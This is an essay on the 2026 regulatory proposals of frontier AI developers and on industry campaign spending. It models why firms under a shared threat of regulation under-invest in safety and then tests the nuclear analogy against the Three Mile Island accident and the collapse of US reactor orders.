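Within five weeks in June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published plans for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* found them remarkably similar. All three wanted outsiders to examine the most capable models before release and the United States to set the terms. They disagreed mainly about who should have the final say.

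Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. The president had attacked Amodei's company, which makes the last condition understandable.

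Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds to police itself under federal supervision. His paper *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers. Of the three plans, this one is closest to INPO, since developers would probably pay most of the cost and have seats on the board. But independent members would hold the majority, and the body would eventually write its own tests without consulting the companies.

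In the Financial Times, Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards and give countries and companies that followed them access to AI. Altman modelled it partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. SiliconANGLE notes that this comparison has a problem, because inspectors can walk around an enrichment plant but outsiders see very little of how a company trains a model inside a data centre.

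None of the three bases his argument on the threat of worse rules after a disaster. Amodei argues from the dangers themselves, especially those of Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments that spring. He sees the backlash as an opportunity because it has made policymakers "unusually open to forward-looking actions". He rejects the idea that AI has a public relations problem, and says people worry because the risks are real. The closest he comes to fearing a backlash is wanting to stop that worry from turning into "formless anger and violence".

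Amodei does worry about bad rules in this essay, specifically rules that come too early. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a law could easily have imposed pointless requirements and missed the most important risks. Anthropic had seen this in its own voluntary safety framework, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95 percent of the compliance work. In its October 2024 warning about "knee-jerk regulation", Anthropic had instead emphasized the danger of waiting too long. The two concerns are compatible, since rules can come too early or too late, but they show how easily a company can use the fear of bad rules to support whatever timing it prefers.

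Hassabis's essay bases its argument on cyber, biological and nuclear risks and on a race that is moving faster than anyone's understanding of the technology. He sounded more like a worried businessman in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), where he called the government's June restrictions on Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call". So a rival's trouble with the government affected him, or at least gave him a good argument. He responded by briefing officials and the heads of other laboratories on a plan for a regulator. He proposed a better process and didn't suggest that Anthropic had worked unsafely.

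In the passages SiliconANGLE quotes, Altman gave two reasons: to guard against commercial pressure that leads to "unsafe racing" and to spread AI's benefits beyond a few companies. In a passage reproduced by Reece (2026), he adds that elected representatives should make the rules, rather than a handful of companies in San Francisco. This last argument is about democracy and would apply even if no accident ever happened.

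If the warning about worse rules were mainly a lobbying device, it should be prominent in three documents written to influence governments, but it is not. However, lobbyists may have come to need the warning less. In 2024, a company had to persuade politicians to care about dangers that no one could yet demonstrate, and the prospect of a panicked Congress passing worse rules later was a reason to act anyway. By the summer of 2026, the dangers could be demonstrated with existing models.

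The proposals did at least get attention. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations write that three days after Hassabis published his, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan modeled on FINRA and developed with the Treasury secretary's involvement. Hassabis had spent months preparing the ground, which makes the speed less surprising.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their backers have also spent heavily on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations from AI developers and key individuals to the industry's political groups before the November midterms. Much of this went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

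The best-known group, Leading the Future, had raised more than $125 million by February 2026. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, who together gave another $25 million. The group holds that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. Sacks also argues against Anthropic that regulation entrenches incumbents. It is a little strange for the group to hold this view when the president of OpenAI, an even better-known incumbent, helped fund it.

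According to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which wants more transparency from AI companies, export controls on chips, and rules on risks such as AI-enabled biological weapons. The group opposes overriding state laws unless a strong federal standard replaces them. Anthropic said it was responding to the "vast resources" of groups that opposed such measures.

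This donation is close to peer pressure. Anthropic gave $20 million to promote laws that would make its rivals disclose more about their safety work, and it could have spent less if it only wanted to look responsible. But the same laws would also bind Anthropic and might suit it commercially. It gave the stakes of AI development as its reason and did not mention any shared loss if a rival had an accident.

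The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to a count by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Of that, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. He lost in June, though he said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

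By autumn Leading the Future was in trouble. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that it received no new donations in the third quarter and had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, with $34 million still in the bank. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, linked the AI groups' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. By Gage's count, the pro-industry groups had spent $27.9 million by 6 November, while groups that favour AI safety or campaign against the industry on populist grounds had spent $44.4 million.

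The AI industry's side did badly in the November general election. Its biggest bet lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). All eleven candidates that two populist groups had targeted lost too. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

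These scores are hard to interpret because Democrats won by a landslide, and many of the losing Republicans would have lost anyway. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. Win rates can also mislead. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races where its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The ballot measures are better evidence because voters were deciding on data centres directly. After the elections, developers who had counted on money to contain a backlash had less reason to rely on it.

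### One warning in support of opposite policies

Anthropic has used the prospect of bad rules to argue for early, narrow ones. In its endorsement of SB 53, it wrote that the question was whether to develop AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". It supported a state law because Congress had not passed a federal one.

OpenAI has used a similar fear to argue for one national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned in July that a "patchwork" of state laws would confuse consumers and divert money from safety work, and that chaos in the states would "only lead to more chaos". In this argument, bad rules come from many legislatures acting separately, with or without a disaster. Lehane still wanted states to keep passing laws as long as they copied one another, and by September he was endorsing more state laws.

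The details of a national standard can matter more than its existence. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws. A company could sincerely support such a bill's safety provisions and still benefit mainly from the removal of state laws.

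Opponents of regulation start from much the same premise as Anthropic. Sacks thinks that frightened politicians pass rules that hurt companies which did nothing wrong, which is the spillover Anthropic warns about. But he blames the people spreading the fear and wants them to stop. Baker, another critic whom Fortune quoted in August, complained that Amodei's warnings had fed opposition to data centres and were making business difficult for AI companies, and called on him to present a more positive image. On this view, AI companies do have a shared stake, and Anthropic endangers the others by talking too much about safety.

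## When a shared threat of regulation changes what one company does

Even if Sacks and Anthropic are right about spillover and every developer knows it, a developer may still refuse to spend money on preventing a disaster, because it would pay the whole cost of a safety measure and get only part of the benefit.

### Five developers and one safety measure

In an example with invented figures, five developers would each lose $20 billion if a disaster at any one of them led to restrictions on the whole industry. One of them could take a safety measure, such as several more weeks of testing, that costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a disaster from 50 percent to 48 percent. The measure is worth only 2 percent of $20 billion, or $0.4 billion, to that company, so it declines. But the measure is worth $2 billion to the five companies together, which is twice its cost.

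Suppose each of the others could take a similar measure and the reductions add up. If all five did so, each would spend $1 billion and gain $2 billion. But whatever the others do, a company is $0.6 billion better off if it declines. So all five decline and end up worse off than if they had agreed.

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compare this problem with overfishing, where every fisher benefits from a healthy fishery but none benefits enough to hold back alone. They build on work by King, Lenox and Barnett, who argued in 2002 that companies in an industry share a "reputation commons" whenever outsiders judge one company by what another has done.

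A disaster usually costs the company at fault more than anyone else, because it also faces lawsuits and loses customers. If being at fault would cost the company in the example a further $30 billion, the measure is worth 2 percent of $50 billion, or $1 billion, which equals its cost. The company then breaks even without any peer pressure, and more than half of its motive comes from its own liability. A developer that tests its own models carefully may therefore have given little thought to restrictions on the industry.

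The invented figures probably overstate the shared stake. Barnett and King studied 92 chemical industry accidents between 1980 and 2000. After an accident with an average number of injuries and no deaths, the company at fault lost about 1.4 percent of its stock-market value within five days, while other companies in the same line of business lost about 0.15 percent. They excluded the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, because it was so extreme. A catastrophe on that scale might spread the losses more evenly.

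A company's own liability also has limits. A company can't lose more than it owns, however much harm it does, and a liability shield like the one OpenAI backed in Illinois would directly reduce the $30 billion. If that figure fell to $20 billion, the measure would be worth $0.8 billion to the company, and fairly little pressure from a rival could make up the difference.

### Pressing a rival, or leaving it to others

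If the company at fault suffers no extra loss, a rival that takes the measure ends up $0.6 billion worse off, so it will be hard to persuade. A developer that persuades it gains $0.4 billion. If pressure has a one in four chance of working, the expected gain from applying it is $0.1 billion.

Pressing a rival also takes staff time, may start a quarrel and invites the rival to point out the critic's own lapses. If this costs a developer $50 million, it still comes out $50 million ahead by pressing alone. But it would gain the full $100 million if one of the other three developers pressed instead. Economists call it second-order free riding when a developer leaves it to others to make somebody do the safety work.

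Sometimes nobody presses as a result. Suppose that the four developers decide separately and that pressure from one works as well as pressure from all four. In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, each developer presses just often enough that the others do equally well by pressing or waiting. With these figures, each presses about one time in five, and there is a 40 percent chance that nobody does, even though the pressure would cost $50 million and be worth $400 million to the four of them. If only two developers could press, the chance that neither did would fall to 25 percent.

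The four could instead pay the rival to take the measure, perhaps by sharing safety research that makes it cheaper. To cover its $0.6 billion loss, each would pay $0.15 billion for a benefit of $0.4 billion. Even if two of them refused, the other two would gain by paying $0.3 billion each, though one paying alone would not. The difficulty is that each company would rather let the others pay. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found similarly that when an industry faces an emissions tax unless it meets a target voluntarily, some of the companies have an incentive to take part even though others free ride.

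Pressure is most valuable when it reaches the least careful company. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, which draws on the case of European chlorine producers, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good, one that depends heavily on the worst performer. If $1 billion spent at a careless developer cut the chance of disaster by 6 percentage points instead of 2, that reduction would be worth $1.2 billion to each of the other developers. Any one of them would gain even if it paid the full $1 billion itself. But the least careful developer may also be the hardest to influence, especially if it is abroad or gives its models away.

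### When a rival's disaster is good for business

The example has assumed so far that restrictions always spread. If they don't, a rival's disaster can be an opportunity. Let *s* be the probability that a disaster at one developer leads to restrictions on the others, which still cost each of them $20 billion. If the restrictions stop at the culprit, suppose that each rival gains $10 billion by taking over its customers and staff. A rival's expected loss from the disaster, in billions of dollars, is then

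20*s* − 10(1 − *s*) = 30*s* − 10,

which is positive only when *s* is greater than one third. At *s* = 1/2 the expected loss is $5 billion, so the safety measure is worth $0.1 billion to a rival, a quarter of the earlier figure. Below one third, the rival has no commercial reason to prevent the disaster, though its staff would presumably still care about the victims.

American brewing seems to have experienced both effects. According to a study described in *Banks' Reputation Commons*, when one state prohibited alcohol, breweries multiplied in neighbouring states. But when too many nearby states banned it, the number of local breweries fell, because the bans threatened the legitimacy of the whole trade.

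Stock prices after accidents reflect the balance between the two effects, and the harm often outweighs the gain. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman in which a drug recall lowered the shares of 50 rival companies by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. In Barnett and King's own data, an average accident cost other chemical companies about 0.3 percent of their value before Bhopal and about 1.1 percent in the five years after it.

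So the shared stake may become much larger after a catastrophe, too late to prevent the first one. Investors may also have expected customers to stay away rather than governments to impose restrictions, so these figures are weak evidence about *s*, which covers only restrictions.

Governments have practical reasons to restrict companies that did nothing wrong. A single policy for an industry is easier to administer than a separate one for each company, and officials often can't tell the careful companies from the careless. When the US government couldn't establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up.

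*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993; journal version 1996) explains why outsiders judge members of a group by one another's conduct. A shared reputation affects conduct only when outsiders can see some, but not all, of what each member does. They would ignore the group's record if they could see everything a member had done, and no member would have a reason to behave well if they could see nothing.

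In his model, some people are always honest, some always cheat, and opportunists cheat when it pays. In a simple case where people generally trust one another, an opportunist stays honest if

*G* < *xδ*(*B* − *b*).

Here *G* is the gain from cheating, *x* is the chance that a partner knows about past cheating, *δ* is the weight the opportunist gives to the next period relative to this one, and *B* − *b* is the benefit of being trusted. Suppose a developer could save $1 billion a year by skimping on tests, public trust is worth $5 billion a year to it, and *δ* is 0.9. It will test properly only if the chance of exposure is more than about 22 percent.

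Tirole also found that one bad episode can leave a group distrusted long after the culprits have gone, because outsiders can't tell newcomers from people who were there. This makes the shared loss larger, but it also weakens the incentive to behave well afterwards, since a clean record does little for a member of a group that nobody trusts. The polls suggest that many people already distrust AI, so an extra safety measure may not bring a developer much goodwill.

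### Acting before the government does

The $20 billion loss in the example follows a disaster, but companies can also face the threat of new rules if they don't improve. Economists have studied this threat mostly in connection with pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1997) found that companies will generally agree to larger pollution cuts when failing to agree is more likely to lead to legislation. But when several companies are involved, free riding can make an agreement less likely.

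*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; published in a journal in 2000) describes how a company might prevent a law. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise a campaign for stricter rules, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. The companies can prevent this by cutting just enough pollution that a further improvement isn't worth campaigning for.

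If campaigning for a law is very expensive, nobody will campaign, so companies don't have to do anything. If it is very cheap, the cuts needed to prevent a campaign may cost so much that companies would rather fight. Between these extremes, companies that coordinate can prevent a law more often than companies that act separately. Companies that act separately still sometimes prevent one when the necessary cut is small, because each knows that the law will come if it doesn't do its share.

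An AI developer is rarely in that position. In the example, its measure lowers the chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points, and no law depends on whether the developer adopts it.

There is fairly good evidence that a threat of regulation changes what companies do. Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals whose release the US government did not regulate at the time. Releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, and releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states with higher estimated membership of conservation groups. Maxwell and colleagues use membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, though conservationists might also have pressured the companies directly.

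A reduction in AI risk is harder to see than a reduction in pollution. Companies had to report their chemical releases every year, so a legislator could see that they had fallen, but nobody can easily see that the chance of an AI disaster has fallen from 50 to 48 percent. A developer that wants political credit for safety may therefore gain more from a measure that legislators can see than from one that lowers the risk.

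The visible measure may not have to be very demanding, either. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less keen on strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. This gives a company a reason to press its rivals to join, but much less reason to press them to do anything difficult.

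A company can even lose by doing more than its rivals. Maxwell points out in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that a company which takes substantial voluntary measures may reveal that it can comply cheaply. If a law passes anyway, the regulator may enforce it more strictly against that company.

### Why lobbying can look like better value

A developer can also try to make the restrictions less harmful. In the example, a disaster has a 50 percent chance of happening. If lobbying beforehand would reduce the developer's loss after a disaster by $2 billion, the lobbying is worth $1 billion. That is two and a half times the value that the shared stake gives the safety measure. The two values would be equal if the chance of a disaster were 20 percent.

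The more likely a disaster seems, the better lobbying looks. If a disaster is certain, lobbying is worth the full $2 billion and the safety measure is worth nothing, because the measure can't prevent the disaster. Executives who believe a major incident is coming therefore have a good commercial reason to brief Congress instead of arguing with a rival about its tests. The example ignores the possibility that the tests could delay the disaster or make it smaller, which would give executives more reason to argue.

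Successful lobbying also makes prevention less attractive. If it reduces a developer's loss from $20 billion to $18 billion, the shared stake makes the safety measure worth $0.36 billion instead of $0.4 billion. The change is small here, but a company that could lobby away most of the loss would have little to fear from a rival's accident. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, Glachant (2003) treats the threat of a law as the outcome of a contest between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby, so companies can weaken the threat meant to discipline them.

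Voluntary measures can help a company's lobbying too. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, companies that have already cut pollution lobby harder, because each further cut would cost them more, and consumers lobby less, because they have less to gain. A company can get this benefit without getting anyone else to behave better.

Lobbying also has a free-rider problem, since softer rules for the whole industry help companies that did nothing to get them. But a company can often lobby for rules that suit it, such as a threshold just above its own size or a requirement it already meets, and keep most of the benefit. A company that presses a rival on safety has a harder time keeping the benefit, because everyone gains from avoiding a disaster.

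Companies can also lobby together instead of improving. Barnett and King note that companies in several voluntary environmental programmes performed no better than companies outside them. They suggest that such programmes might still protect an industry by coordinating its lobbying or reassuring the public after an accident.

### The conditions that make pressure work

Self-regulation does sometimes succeed. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared fisheries, forests and water supplies. In Barnett and King's summary, she found that they could protect what they shared when they were able to negotiate common rules, watch one another and enforce the rules. For companies that face a shared threat of regulation, the conditions are roughly these:

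- there are few companies;
- they can see one another's conduct;
- they can impose sanctions;
- a credible regulator stands behind them.

When an industry has few companies, each finds it harder to assume that another will do the pressing. If the industry's total loss is fixed at $100 billion, each of five companies loses $20 billion, but each of fifty loses only $2 billion, and a 2-percentage-point cut in the chance of disaster is worth $40 million to each of the fifty. This condition is uncertain, though, because Maxwell and colleagues found that the number of companies has an ambiguous effect in their model, and they cite work by Arora and Cason in which voluntary pollution cuts were more likely in industries not dominated by a few companies.

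The effect of visible conduct depends on who can see it. If the public can see which company was careless, that company will bear more of the blame and the others less. This is good for safety, but it reduces the shared stake. According to research that Maxwell and colleagues cite, when the US government began publishing companies' toxic releases, the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Each was probably protecting its own reputation. Peer pressure is most useful when rivals can see carelessness that the public can't, as engineers at competing laboratories perhaps can.

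Sanctions have to cost the rival more than it would save by refusing, which in the example is $0.6 billion if the company at fault faces no extra loss. Tirole notes that a firm can protect its reputation by dismissing employees who produce bad work. An industry can't dismiss a competitor, but it can exclude one from a club that provides something valuable, such as shared research or a certificate that insurers ask for. If members paid in advance for the club to have its own inspectors, that would also reduce second-order free riding, because no single company would have to be the first to confront a rival.

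Competition law limits what such a club can do. Barnett and King write that antitrust laws in many industries forbid central industry bodies from controlling and sanctioning their members. Maxwell and colleagues argue that antitrust policy should let companies coordinate on voluntary pollution cuts, because coordination would lead to more cuts. The same argument might apply to AI safety, but an agreement to delay releases would also restrict what customers can buy, so a competition authority would have good reason to scrutinize it.

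A regulator can impose sanctions that companies can't, for instance by inspecting a developer that its peers have reported. It also has to convince companies that it will act if they fail to improve and that it will hold back, or at least go easier on them, if they succeed. Fear of regulation gives a developer no reason to press its rivals on safety if it expects harsh rules whatever they do, or no rules at all.

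## Whether Three Mile Island ended new US reactor orders

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident is the best-known case of one company bringing restrictions on a whole industry, but the earlier fall in orders makes it weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. It did cost every operator money, mostly at plants already running or half built.

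### What happened on 28 March 1979

The accident began at about four in the morning with a failure in the non-nuclear part of the plant, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Pumps stopped supplying the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, and a valve opened to relieve the rising pressure. The valve then stuck open, but the control-room instruments indicated that it was shut. Cooling water escaped as steam. No instrument showed the water level around the core, and another reading suggested that there was plenty, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply. The core overheated and partly melted.

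Very little radiation escaped. The roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray, and studies found no detectable health effects.

### Orders before and after the accident

The figures below come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. After ordering a reactor, a utility needed a permit to build it and a licence to run it at full power.

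| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Construction permits | Full-power licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
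| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1985 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

From 1972 to 1974 utilities ordered 108 reactors, or 36 a year. Over the next four years they ordered 13, about three a year, and cancelled 37. Koomey and Nathan Hultman note in their essay *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

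Counting construction permits instead of reactor orders makes the accident look more decisive. Regulators issued 13 permits in 1978, two in 1979 (the year of the accident) and none afterwards. Permits lagged behind orders, and by the time of the accident there were hardly any new orders left to turn into permits.

In *Three Mile Island* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2013), Hultman and Koomey found that 40 percent of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The table's source gives a similar share, 53 of 124. Hultman and Koomey accept that the accident affected public opinion and regulation, but argue that it was not the only cause of the decline, because other causes were already present.

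Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view, that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and led to decades of stagnation. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the fleet grew from 69 operable reactors at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990 as utilities finished plants they had ordered earlier. Just Security links the accident with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, but a comparison of the years before and after could reflect a decline that began earlier.

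Three Mile Island didn't cause the collapse in reactor orders, but it may have helped to prevent a recovery in the 1980s, which is a better defence of the popular account. Orders might have recovered without the accident, but utilities had little need for new plants. They normally keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak demand. By Koomey's figures, the surplus reached 35 percent in 1975 and stayed between 30 and 41 percent until 1984. That year the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, called nuclear power an option that no utility would seriously consider. The accident had probably contributed to that reluctance.

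### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

The main reason was that people began to use less electricity than utilities had expected. Demand had grown by about 7 percent a year since 1960, enough to double every ten years, and utilities ordered reactors expecting that growth to continue. Then the 1973 oil embargo raised fuel prices and helped cause a recession. In 1975 demand didn't grow at all, according to *What Can Be Done to Revive the Nuclear Option?* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor.

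Utilities cut their forecasts of demand growth well before the accident. Regional forecasts of annual growth in summer peak demand fell from between 7.3 and 10.8 percent in 1971 to between 3.3 and 6 percent in 1978, according to a table in the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). At 3 percent a year, demand takes more than 23 years to double, so a utility could put off a reactor for a decade without running short.

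The same 1983 study collected the reasons for 100 cancellations between 1972 and 1982 from utilities and state commission decisions. Lower expected demand was a reason in 52 cases, difficulty in raising money in 44, and changing or uncertain regulation in 38. Many utilities gave several reasons, but none gave regulation alone. If the accident had been the turning point, one would expect utilities to cite regulation more often in the later years, but there was no noticeable increase. Utilities may not have been entirely candid, and few would have volunteered that they had managed a project badly.

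Demand can't be the whole explanation, because it should have affected coal plants just as much. Over the same period utilities cancelled only 39 units that burned coal, oil or gas. Reactors took longer to build and cost 30 to 100 percent more than coal plants, so a utility that was short of money saved more by cancelling a reactor.

Many utilities were short of money by the mid-1970s. In 1965, 89 percent of a sample of investor-owned utilities had bond ratings above Baa, the grade at which many institutions stopped buying. By 1975 only half did. Interest rates rose to around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, and some utilities were paying over $1 million a day in interest. That peak came too late to explain why orders collapsed in 1975, but its effects are easy to confuse with those of the accident because the two happened so close together.

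Safety rules were also tightening before 1979. A court ruled in 1971 that developers of nuclear plants had to go through full environmental reviews, and regulators added other requirements, such as earthquake protection. In March 1975, a fire damaged safety cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the NRC responded to this one operator's accident with extensive new rules for every plant, including those already running.

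Some of these rules followed from the industry's own haste. Utilities had moved to much larger reactors before anyone had much experience running them, and new safety problems appeared as the larger ones came into service. Koomey adds that builders started work on many reactors with as little as 10 percent of the design complete. When rebuilding part of a plant raised its cost, a new rule and the unfinished design might both have been responsible.

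### Whether regulation made reactors expensive

The best evidence that the accident raised costs comes from a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, which compares the "overnight" costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, meaning what each would have cost if the builder had paid no interest. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, where two of the researchers worked, reports that costs and building times jumped for American reactors that were under construction when the accident happened. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke writes that their median cost was 2.8 times that of reactors finished before the accident, and their median building time was 2.2 times as long.

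New rules probably caused part of this increase, but the surplus of capacity also affected reactors finished after 1979, and many utilities deliberately slowed their construction. Building times had already been lengthening. Reactors that entered service between 1971 and 1974 had taken an average of 6.8 years to build, and those of 1975 and 1976 had taken 8.7, according to GAO. Management also affected building times. Florida Power and Light finished its second St Lucie reactor in six years, while Pacific Gas and Electric took more than 14 years to finish its Diablo Canyon plant.

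Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected strongly to the study's methods, above all to its omission of interest. A reactor can take ten years to build, and the owner has to pay interest on the borrowed money throughout. But they agree with the study that the accident raised costs through new rules, and add that it also delayed construction, which increased the interest owed. If they are right, the 2.8 figure understates what the accident cost the owners of half-built plants, though it still doesn't show that the accident caused the whole increase.

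Koomey and Hultman point out that reactor costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. But a chart with the AEI version of Pielke's article shows that French costs rose less than American ones. This is consistent with the accident having worsened an existing problem, although France differed from the United States in many other ways.

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) divided the cost of a standard Westinghouse reactor into 61 items and tracked them from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services and on-site supervision, accounted for 72 percent of the increase in cost. The amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, right after the accident.

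They then looked more closely at the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, and attributed about 30 percent of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with the work. That figure covers four decades and a small part of the plant, so it doesn't measure the accident's effect. Some of the other causes, such as design changes and low morale, were also partly reactions to safety rules. But the study makes it hard to believe regulation was the only problem. In interviews, construction workers reported being unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management, such as missing tools and crews getting in one another's way.

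### What the accident changed for every operator

For ten months after the accident, the NRC issued no operating licences. It also began to require, for each new licence, an approved plan for evacuating the surrounding area, prepared with the help of state and local authorities.

The evacuation rule gave local opponents something close to a veto. Massachusetts refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Seabrook plant, just across the border in New Hampshire, and the plant's main owners went bankrupt. In New York, state and local authorities also refused to co-operate, and the completed Shoreham plant received its full licence only in April 1989. It closed permanently two months later. The Three Mile Island accident had helped to stop Shoreham ten years later, though the plant was in a different state and had a different owner.

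Plants that already had licences had to change as well. The NRC lists new requirements for fire protection, piping, backup water supplies, operator training and control-room instruments. Operators had to report significant events immediately and rehearse emergencies several times a year, and the NRC placed at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The industry also set up INPO to police itself.

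The cost of all this is hard to estimate. GAO estimated that the industry had spent about $5 billion by 1982 on modifying plants after they had received their permits or licences, but that includes changes required before the accident. Georgia Power blamed new regulations for about $2.2 billion of the nearly $9 billion cost of its Vogtle plant. The company had a reason to blame regulators, since the state refused to let it charge customers for almost $1 billion that auditors attributed to bad management. It had also suspended the project and cancelled two of the four planned reactors in 1974, when demand fell.

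The owners of unfinished reactors had the most to lose. Utilities had 125 reactors on order or under construction at the end of 1978, by a calculation from government figures. They finished 51 and cancelled 71, and three were still unfinished in 2003. The accident surely caused some of those cancellations, but perhaps fewer than one would think. Utilities cancelled about nine reactors a year from 1975 to 1978 and ten a year from 1979 to 1984. The later cancellations were more painful because by then utilities were abandoning plants they had started to build.

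More than 70 percent of Americans supported nuclear power in the 1960s and the first half of the 1970s, according to GAO, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed its expansion, according to Just Security. Nuclear experts also told GAO that trouble at the government's weapons reactors made the public more hostile to commercial reactors, even though the two worked quite differently. Utility executives believed that one more serious incident could prevent a second generation of reactors. They felt strongly that they had a shared stake, though they were probably wrong about how much damage Three Mile Island had done.

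### How far the comparison applies to AI

Three Mile Island is good evidence that a government can make a whole industry bear the consequences of one company's accident, even one that hurts nobody. But nuclear power was already shrinking by then, and its customers, the utilities, had more capacity than they could use, so the case is poor evidence that an accident can stop a growing industry.

AI is growing very fast in 2026, and businesses and governments already depend on it, so a disaster is less likely to end its development. Predicting that AI will decline as reactor orders did requires a reason to expect demand for AI to collapse.

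But a temporary restriction costs a company more when it is growing. A utility with a third more capacity than it needed could wait ten months for a licence without losing much business, and might even have welcomed the delay. A developer that kept up Anthropic's recent growth of 45 percent a quarter would triple its revenue in nine months, so a pause of that length could cost it far more, and it would still have to pay its computing bills. In this respect, developers are more like the owners of the 125 unfinished reactors than the utilities that had stopped ordering.

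AI developers would also bear more of the loss themselves. Utilities spent about $10 billion on the 100 reactors they had cancelled by 1982, but state commissions let them recover much of it through electricity bills, and tax deductions covered another part. The Energy Information Administration concluded that customers and taxpayers had paid the great majority. AI developers have no captive customers to charge for an abandoned model, so they have more reason than the utilities had to fear the losses a rival's accident might cause them.

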